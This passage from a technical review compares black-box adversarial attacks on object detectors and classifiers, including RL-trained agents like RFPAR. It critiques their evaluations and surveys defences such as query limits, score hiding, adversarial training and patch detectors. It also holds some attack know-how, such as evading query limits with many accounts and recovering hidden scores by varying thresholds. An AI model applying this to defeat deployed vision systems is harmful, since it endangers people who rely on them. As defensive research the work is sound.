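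BlackCAtt's basic versions are decision-based, needing only the label and position of the box. On images with a single detection, they made YOLOv11 miss the object in about 30% of cases under a strict limit on visible change. Adding noise around the edge of the box succeeded in 10% of cases.

With access to confidence scores, BlackCAtt can also restrict other attacks to the causal pixels. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested this on the same detector:

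| Attack | Limit | Success in removing the object | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | L2 | 27.7% | 274 |
| PRFA | L2 | 17.7% | Not comparable |
| Sparse-RS | 0.5% of the image | 76.9% | 432 |
| Sparse-RS, causal pixels only | 0.5% of the image | 64.1% | 268 |
| BlackCAtt's own few-pixel attack | 0.5% of the image | 58.2% | 133 |

BlackCAtt's few-pixel attack uses about 299 fewer queries per attack than Sparse-RS, a random search that changes few pixels, but this count leaves out about 2,125 model calls per image for finding the causal pixels. BlackCAtt would therefore use fewer model calls overall only after eight attacks on the same image, and its success rate is lower. However, its perturbation is less visible, and it indicates which part of the image the detector relied on.

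In the table, Sparse-RS removed the object far more often than Square Attack or PRFA did, without any learned policy. The comparison isn't equal, because its perturbations were about 2.6 times the L2 limit of the other two. Even so, changing a few pixels drastically can remove objects more often than changing many pixels slightly, and any advantage RFPAR gained this way would not come from reinforcement learning.

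### RFPAR against PRFA and GARSDC

Song and colleagues compare RFPAR with these two attacks on "YOLO". They report that RFPAR matches GARSDC's reduction in mAP with 52.8% fewer queries. But the three attacks faced different detectors under different limits:

| | RFPAR | GARSDC | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported reduction in mAP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Reported average queries | 1,270 | 2,691 | 2,949 |
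| Detector | YOLOv8n | YOLOX | YOLOv3 |
| Limit | Few pixels, any change in value | L∞ of 0.05, any number of pixels | L∞ of 0.05, any number of pixels |
| mAP before and after | 0.398, 0.111 | 0.52, 0.23 | 0.45, 0.24 |
| Share of mAP lost | 72% | 56% | 47% |

The figures for GARSDC and PRFA are identical to those in the original papers, so Song and colleagues very probably copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. The query count for RFPAR differs slightly from the 1,254 in their main results.

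The choice of detector alone can change the outcome by more than the gap in this table. Under the same limit, GARSDC lowered mAP by 0.29 on YOLOX and by 0.50 on ATSS, where it also needed a third fewer queries. An attack tested on an easier detector could therefore appear much more efficient.

ATSS is the only detector that all three papers tested, but its clean mAP was 0.54 in the GARSDC and PRFA papers and only 0.227 in Song and colleagues' experiment. GARSDC reduced mAP by 0.50 and RFPAR by 0.22, so GARSDC looks stronger by absolute reduction, the measure that Song and colleagues use. RFPAR looks stronger by the share of the clean score removed, which was 97% for RFPAR and 93% for GARSDC. The two results don't come from the same images and model.

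The limits also don't show which perturbation is smaller, because that depends on the norm. On a 640 by 480 image, changing every colour value by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 48. RFPAR changed 2,043 values on average at its largest budget, for an L2 norm of at most 45. The two are similar in L2, but RFPAR's perturbation is far smaller in L0 and up to 20 times as large in L∞.

RFPAR may well need fewer queries than GARSDC, but this comparison can't show that it does. A fair test would run the attacks on the same detector with the same images and stopping rule. It should also include Sparse-RS with RFPAR's L0 limit, to show whether the policy improves on a random search over the same kind of change.

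#### Stronger evidence on classifiers

The comparison on image classifiers is more informative. Song and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers with RFPAR and three few-pixel attacks that do not train a policy. The strongest of these was Pixle, which copies pixels from one place in the image to another. RFPAR succeeded on about 87% of images on average, compared with 75% for Pixle, and used about a quarter fewer queries.

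RFPAR's lead was smaller on some transformers. On Swin-V2, it succeeded on 69.4% of images with up to 200 rounds, compared with 66.8% for Pixle. With the usual limit of 100 rounds, RFPAR succeeded on only 46.2%.

Part of RFPAR's advantage may come from being able to set a pixel to an extreme value, while Pixle can use only colours already in the image. The experiment compares two complete attacks, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of learning.

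### The claim of near white-box strength

Song and colleagues also argue that RFPAR is nearly as effective as white-box attacks. Their evidence is a vision transformer that had undergone adversarial training, which means that its training images included adversarial ones. RFPAR fooled it on 46.3% of the images it had classified correctly. They applied this rate to the model's clean accuracy of 69.10%:

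69.10% × (1 − 0.463) = 37.11%.

They then compared the result with figures from the paper that introduced the model. That paper reported 34.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and 37.52% under PGD with 100 steps.

The numbers are close, but they measure robustness to different changes. AutoAttack and PGD usually limit how much each colour value can change but allow changes to every pixel. RFPAR changed 547 values on average, with no limit on the size of each change. Adversarial training mainly protects a model against the kind of perturbation used in training. If the model was trained on small changes to all pixels, its defence was stronger against the white-box attacks than against RFPAR.

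The estimate of 37.11% also has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, because it is based on about 1,000 images. The difference from PGD is much smaller than that, so it doesn't show that RFPAR is stronger than PGD on this model.

To support the claim, RFPAR would have to be compared with a white-box attack that changes equally few pixels on the same images. Such an attack might do far better than 37%, because it could use gradients to choose the pixels. The comparison between RIBA and PGD on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier is fairer, since both attacks keep the change to each colour value small. The two tied, but the test used only 100 images, which is too few to show small differences.

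### What a pretrained policy gains

Domico and colleagues ran their own baselines on the same unseen images, so their comparison avoids many of these problems. They report that a trained agent achieved up to 17% more successes with 31% fewer queries than the best baseline.

Both figures come from one case, the attack on VGG-16 with SVHN. RL Min Norm succeeded on 65% of the images with an average of 186 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 48% with an average of 273. The gain of 17% is in percentage points. But RL Min Norm has no fixed limit on distortion, and its successful perturbations were 40% larger, with an average L2 norm of 0.42 compared with 0.30 for Square Attack. An attack that can change the image more should succeed more often.

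RL Max Loss obeys the same limit of 0.30 as Square Attack, which makes it the better test:

| Dataset and classifier | Success, RL Max Loss | Success, Square Attack | Queries, RL Max Loss | Queries, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% | 315 | 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 61% | 259 | 350 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% | 31% | 332 | 344 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 48% | 285 | 263 |
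| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 48% | 255 | 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% | 29% | 344 | 262 |

The agent had a higher success rate than Square Attack in four of the six cases and needed fewer queries in four, though not the same four. Across all six, the agent succeeded on an average of 48% of images and Square Attack on 45%, and each used about 300 queries. The policy is clearly useful against VGG-16, but its overall advantage over random search is small.

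The other two baselines did worse. Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries, succeeded on 8% to 47% of images, and HopSkipJump on 12% to 38%. HopSkipJump receives only the predicted label, so its result is weak evidence of how an agent compares with other attacks that receive probabilities.

### When training pays for itself

A pretrained policy has to save enough queries on later images to make up for those it used in training. The break-even number of images is

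N = training queries / (baseline queries per image − policy queries per image).

Domico and colleagues trained for 1,200 policy updates, with one query per step, but do not give the number of steps per update. If they used the default of 2,048 in Stable-Baselines3, their software library, training took about 2.46 million queries (1,200 × 2,048).

| Case, RL Max Loss against Square Attack | Queries saved per successful attack | Break-even number |
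|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91 | 27,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 20 | 123,000 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 18 | 137,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 12 | 205,000 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | None | Never |

Even in the best case, the break-even number is more than five times the 5,000 unseen CIFAR-10 images in the experiment. This number is proportional to the assumed number of steps per update, so it would be about 1,700 with 128 steps instead of 2,048.

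The calculation is harsh on the policy in one respect, because the averages cover only successful attacks. A failed attack uses queries up to the step limit, so a higher success rate also saves queries. If q is the average for a success, p the success rate and M the step limit, the expected cost per success is

q + M(1 − p)/p.

If both attacks have a limit of 1,000 queries, each success on SVHN with VGG-16 takes about 922 queries with the policy and 1,356 with Square Attack. The difference rises from 18 to 435 queries per success, and the policy breaks even after about 5,700 successes. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the break-even point falls from 27,000 successes to about 14,600. Testers should therefore also count the queries used in failed attacks.

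Pretraining makes most sense for someone who will attack thousands of images on a model that stays the same. If the developer updates the model, the policy may need more training, which would again take many attacks to justify. Domico and colleagues suggest training on a substitute to avoid suspicious queries to the target. This would also save most of the resources needed for training if the substitute takes few resources to run, but the policy would have to transfer to the target, which they did not test.

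These numbers come from classifiers tested on small images. Attacking a detector might take more queries per image, which would leave more room to reduce the number of queries, but the policy might also need longer training.

### Choosing an attack

The table lists the main options for a tester. The costs come from different models and limits, so they indicate only the rough scale.

| Attack | Access | Cost per image | Training cost | Perturbation | Best use |
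|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (AFOG, NumbOD) | Weights | 10 to 50 forward and backward passes | None | Small change to most pixels | First test of a detector whose weights are available |
| Transfer attack | Weights of a substitute | Gradient steps on the substitute, no search queries to the target | None if a substitute exists | Small change to most pixels | Targets that allow very few queries |
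| Search without a policy (PRFA, GARSDC) | Boxes and scores; GARSDC also needs substitutes | About 1,800 to 3,900 queries | None | Small change to many pixels | Baseline for any learned black-box attack |
| BlackCAtt | Boxes and labels; scores optional | About 2,125 model calls, plus the attack | None | Change limited to causal pixels | Finding out what a detection depends on |
| Per-image agent (RFPAR) | Boxes and scores | About 1,250 to 1,700 queries | None beyond the queries for each image | Extreme change to few pixels | Testing few-pixel changes on a closed detector |
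| Pretrained policy (RL Max Loss, tested on classifiers) | Class probabilities | About 255 to 344 queries per success | About 2.5 million queries under the assumption above | Small total change, measured by L2 | Thousands of images against one unchanged model |

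## Checking a result and strengthening the detector

Published attacks on detectors are hard to compare because researchers choose their own datasets, success criteria and perturbation limits. Winter and colleagues reviewed these attacks and concluded that a fair comparison from the published figures was almost impossible. They proposed a common benchmark and used it to run four attacks on seven detectors. None of the four uses a learned policy, so readers of a paper on a learned attack still have to check the result themselves.

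### Access and the definition of success

A paper should list every output the attacker received, so that readers can check whether the attack depends on information a real target would not return. For example, Winter and colleagues point out that EBAD, though some papers classify it as black-box, refines its perturbation using the attacked model's loss, which a detection service does not normally return.

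The paper also needs an exact definition of success, because a lenient one makes an attack look stronger. An EBAD attack succeeds if the detector gives the chosen object the intended wrong class in a box with an IoU above 0.3. Other papers require an IoU of 0.5, or also count a badly placed box as a success. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because of these differences.

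### mAP and removal rate together

The removal rate alone doesn't show new false alarms or correct boxes that remain just below the confidence threshold. mAP accounts for both, but it doesn't show how many objects disappeared. In one driving video, RFPAR removed 94% of the objects while mAP fell by only 0.05.

Winter and colleagues add two measures that help identify the kind of damage an attack does. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label does not affect it. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. When EBAD attacked YOLOv3, mAP fell by 74.5%, which could mean missing or mislabelled objects. APloc fell by only 19.5% and CSR by 51.0%, so much of the damage came from wrong labels.

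CSR falls when a detector misses an object, because the formula divides by all real objects, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localization errors. Suppose a detector correctly labels all ten cars, and an attack then makes it miss two and label four as trucks. CSR falls from 1 to 0.4. Dividing the four correct labels by the eight cars the detector still finds gives 0.5, which measures the mislabelling alone.

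### The size and visibility of the perturbation

Without a stated limit on changes to the image, an attack may succeed only because it makes larger changes than other attacks do. The limit also has to apply to the final image. In EBAD, the parameter ε is the largest permitted change to any colour value in the finished image, while in CAA, another attack in the benchmark, it limits only a single step. A third attack, OSFD, changed values by up to 7 when ε was 5. A tester should therefore measure the saved images instead of relying on ε.

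Even a correctly measured norm can be a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is to people. OSFD had the lowest L∞ norm in the benchmark, but its LPIPS score, which measures how differently a neural network represents the original and perturbed images, was 0.19. EBAD scored 0.11 at its lowest setting, although its L∞ norm was higher. Winter and colleagues could hardly see perturbations with average LPIPS scores below 0.2 and noticed clear artefacts above 0.3, but they did not test these thresholds on other people.

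In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) showed 127 participants clean photographs and images from four black-box attacks on a classifier, and asked how altered each image looked. All four attacks had the same L∞ limit of 0.05, which PRFA and GARSDC also use on detectors.

| Attack | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT, which changes frequency components | 82% |
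| ECLIPSE, which smooths its changes | 63% |
| SimBA, which changes single colour values | 27% |
| Square Attack | 9% |

The researchers recruited participants through student mailing lists and social media, so most were probably under 30. Even so, the differences are large enough to show that an L∞ limit does not make a perturbation invisible. The survey did not include RFPAR's scattered extreme pixels, so their visibility needs to be tested separately.

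### Queries, failures and random seeds

A paper that leaves out training queries understates how many queries a pretrained policy needs. Domico and colleagues' policy, for example, used an estimated 2.5 million training queries and would have to attack tens of thousands of images before it saved that many. The total should also include queries that the researchers used to tune settings on the target.

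Average query counts that cover only successful attacks leave out the queries used in failed ones. In the experiment by Panebianco and colleagues, Square Attack used fewer queries than ECLIPSE but failed on 13 of 150 images, despite a limit of 10,000 attempts per image. A paper should either include failures in the average or report their number and the query limit separately.

A result from a single training run may be lucky. If the standard deviation between random seeds is four percentage points, the best of five runs will typically be almost five points above the average, so a researcher who reports only that run can appear to have improved the method without changing it. Papers should report the average and the spread over all runs.

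In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) used one fixed seed so that every patch appeared at the same positions in the same images. This makes comparisons between patches fairer, but it does not show how much the results would vary if the patches were retrained.

### Baselines and unseen images

Baselines copied from other papers may have been measured on a different model, even if it has the same name. Winter and colleagues tested TOG on two implementations of YOLOv3. It lowered mAP from 78.7% to 1.9% on the implementation used by TOG's inventors, but only from 75.8% to 59.5% on the other. Researchers therefore have to identify the exact weights and software version they attack, and run every baseline on them.

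Resizing an attacked image can also weaken the attack. AFOG lowered DETR's mAP to 13.2% on images at the size used during the attack, but mAP recovered to 66.6% when Winter and colleagues resized these images to their original dimensions. Resizing could weaken RFPAR too, because it blends an altered pixel with its neighbours. A tester can check this by saving the attacked image at its original size and submitting it again.

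A baseline should also separate the effect of the search from the effect of covering or disturbing the image. Bayer and colleagues found that plain grey patches placed on people lowered average precision from 0.59 to 0.52, and then measured how much further optimized patches lowered it. The equivalent control for RFPAR would be the same number of extreme pixels at random positions.

A pretrained policy needs to be tested on images it did not see during training, since it may have learned changes that work only on the training images. Video data has to be split by recording, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

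### A detector can resist one attack and not another

Which detector looks most robust can depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on 500 COCO images with seven detectors, using each in turn as the target and as the substitute for computing perturbations. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost 43.38% of its mAP when it was also the substitute, more than any other detector. With the other six detectors as substitutes, it lost only 4.41% on average, less than any other detector.

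Nguyen and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box and black-box attacks is not correlated. Their figures only weakly support this, because seven detectors are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and RetinaNet did badly in both tests. But the YOLOv3 result shows that one kind of robustness does not guarantee the other. The 4.41% figure comes from perturbations computed on other models, and an agent that learns from the target's own responses may find weaknesses they missed.

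Winter and colleagues found a similar contrast between detectors. OSFD reduced mAP by at least 67% on six of their seven detectors, but by only 15% to 40% on DINO, a recent transformer-based detector. The other attacks reduced DINO's mAP by less than 5%. The gap seems to be specific to DINO, which also had the highest clean mAP. Winter and colleagues describe it as a gap between convolutional networks and transformers, but DETR is also transformer-based, and every version of OSFD reduced its mAP by about 90%. Perturbations computed on a detector with a similar backbone reduced DINO's mAP the most.

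In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, detectors lost more accuracy on small objects than on medium or large ones. The removal rate on images full of distant pedestrians may therefore look high for reasons unrelated to the attack. Reporting the rate separately by object size would show this.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

The simplest defence against an agent is to limit how many queries it can make. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries in a short period. RFPAR needed more than that for an average COCO image, so the limit would interrupt a typical attack, though the agent might already have removed several objects by then. On the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked, the average was about 500 queries, so the same limit would give much less protection.

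A query limit would slow policy training more. At 1,000 queries a day, 2.5 million training queries would take almost seven years. An attacker could try to avoid this delay by using many accounts or by training on a substitute detector.

Nguyen and colleagues allowed only ten queries per image in their evaluation, because a defence might detect thousands of queries. RFPAR could not complete a single round with ten queries, because a round ends only after 20 trials without sufficient progress.

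A limit of 1,000 queries does not affect someone who uploads a few photographs, but a camera that sends 20 frames per second would reach it in 50 seconds. Query limits therefore suit services for single images better than video systems.

A service can also look for runs of similar images. The queries in one round of RFPAR all start from the same image and differ in at most a few dozen pixels, so a program that stores compact fingerprints of recent images could recognise them. It could then block the account, which ends the attack, or return misleading scores, which corrupts the reward. But the service has to keep a record of its users' images, and it might wrongly flag a fixed camera pointed at an empty street, which also sends nearly identical images. Panebianco and colleagues note that newer attacks can evade such monitoring, although a sudden rise in queries may still reveal them.

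Some perturbations can be detected from a single image. Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise attacked images from their frequency spectrum. It separated Square Attack's images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC for ECLIPSE was 0.50. A similar classifier might recognise RFPAR's isolated pixels, but the experiment did not include them.

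### Hiding or rounding the scores

Hiding the confidence scores removes most of the shaped reward and leaves RFPAR's agent only the count of removed objects. Rounding the scores has a weaker effect. If the service rounds to one decimal place, a fall from 0.90 to 0.86 is invisible, while a fall from 0.86 to 0.84 appears as 0.1. The agent can respond by making larger changes to the image, which are more likely to push the score across a rounding boundary.

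Neither measure stops an attack that needs only labels, such as SegPAR or RLGPA. Panebianco and colleagues describe label-only attacks as generally less efficient, so hiding scores mainly raises the number of queries an attack needs. It may not even do that if users can set the confidence threshold, because an attacker could submit the same image at different thresholds and halve the range of possible scores each time. Seven queries would determine one object's score to within 1/128.

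Ordinary users also lose out, because they need scores to rank detections, balance missed objects against false alarms, and pass uncertain cases to a person. Panebianco and colleagues observe that commercial vision services often return scores, which suggests that customers want them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the reward visible but makes it harder to earn, because the same change lowers the detector's confidence less. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on different sets of attacked images and then measured its mAP:

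| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean images | Under OSFD | Under EBAD, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Clean images | 75.8% | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% |

The mixture protects against both attacks and lowers performance on clean images by less than three percentage points. Training on clean images alone also helped against EBAD. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the test images resembling the new training images. Studies of adversarial training should therefore include clean-only training as a control. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an improvement from ordinary fine-tuning to the attacked images.

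These results probably overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts. The detector trained on OSFD scored slightly higher under CAA's weaker setting (73.9%) than on clean images (73.5%), which would be surprising if the attacker had recomputed the perturbations for that detector.

Bayer and colleagues let the attacker adapt by hardening YOLOv10 against patches, optimizing new patches on the hardened detector, and training it again, for up to five cycles. Average precision for people on clean images stayed close to its original 0.59. Detectors trained on all the earlier patches resisted new ones better than detectors trained only on the latest, but new patches continued to work, and they conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. An agent that queries the hardened detector adapts in the same way. The hardened detector runs as fast as before, so the drawbacks are the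 lost accuracy and the repeated training.

### Defences against patches

Many patch defences find the suspicious region and blank it out or repair it before the image reaches the detector. An agent that places a patch would then barely change the detector's scores and would receive almost no reward unless it learned patches that the defence fails to recognise.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patch from 13 attacks. Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. NutNet, which uses a generative model to locate patches, raised it to 76.5%, and PAD, which looks for regions that do not fit the scene, raised it to 76.1%. NutNet was also among the fastest defences, while PAD needed about 30 seconds per image. In tests with a real camera, PAD tended to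 mistake people for patches, which is a serious fault in a pedestrian detector.

The best defence against fixed patches was not the best against adaptive patches, which the attacker optimized with full knowledge of the defence. PAD remained fairly robust to adaptive patches, but several other defences did not. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD relies on a large segmentation model, which makes gradient-based optimization difficult. DIFFender was weaker than NutNet against fixed patches but resisted adaptive ones better because it involves randomness.

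An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients, so PAD's main advantage might not protect against it. Zheng and colleagues used only white-box attacks, so their results can't show whether it does. Their results also don't cover scattered pixels like RFPAR's, which give a patch detector no connected region to find.

#### A detector that keeps changing

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses small networks to turn random numbers into new adjustments to the detector's weights for every frame. This produces ten detectors, each of which also shuffles the pixels within small blocks in its own order. A patch that fools one detector often fails on others. AdROD-I runs all ten continuously and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that a patch is hiding a real object. AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and activates the others when a tracked object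 suddenly disappears.

The table compares AdROD-I with other defences. The success rates are for one patch attack on stop signs and one on cars, and the running time is relative to the undefended YOLO detector.

| Defence | Attack success, stop signs | Attack success, cars | Clean mAP@50 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 91.3% | 0.562 | 1.0 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 89.5% | 0.537 | 6.7 |
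| LGS, which smooths sharp textures | 52.1% | 64.8% | 0.472 | 1.1 |
| SAC, which segments and removes patches | 72.8% | 64.4% | 0.558 | 5.6 |
| ObjectSeeker, which masks parts of the image in turn | 65.1% | 91.3% | 0.557 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 61.4% | 0.539 | 1.0 |
| AdROD-I | 19.5% | 24.7% | 0.541 | 13.1 |

Adversarial training matched AdROD-I on stop signs, which it had trained on, but did much worse on cars. SAC had no effect on this stop-sign patch, but it doubled average precision in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so a defence that works on one set of patches may not work on another.

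AdROD-II adds 3% to the running time when there is no attack, but during an attack it takes about five times as long as the undefended detector. It cannot help if the detector never finds the object. In an outdoor test with a printed patch, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of frames with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. Protection was much weaker in a separate recording from a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, where the sign appeared smaller. There, the attack success rate fell from 75.9% to 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II.

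Wu, Guo and colleagues also tested attackers who knew AdROD's design but not the random numbers in use, and who could generate their own versions of its detectors. The strongest of these attacks raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%.

The changing detectors would make an agent's reward noisy. Suppose the confidence in an object varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if none of the agent's changes has an effect, the best of 50 trials will appear to lower the confidence by about 0.11. RFPAR would store that image in its memory as progress and build on it. The agent could average several queries for each image, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries.

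This effect remains a prediction. None of the defence evaluations by Winter, Zheng, Bayer, Wu and their colleagues includes an attack policy trained by reinforcement learning. RFPAR and RIBA have been tested against defended classifiers, but an equivalent test on a detector would require training the agent against the complete defended system. Replaying images that an agent produced for the undefended detector would show only whether those old perturbations still work.
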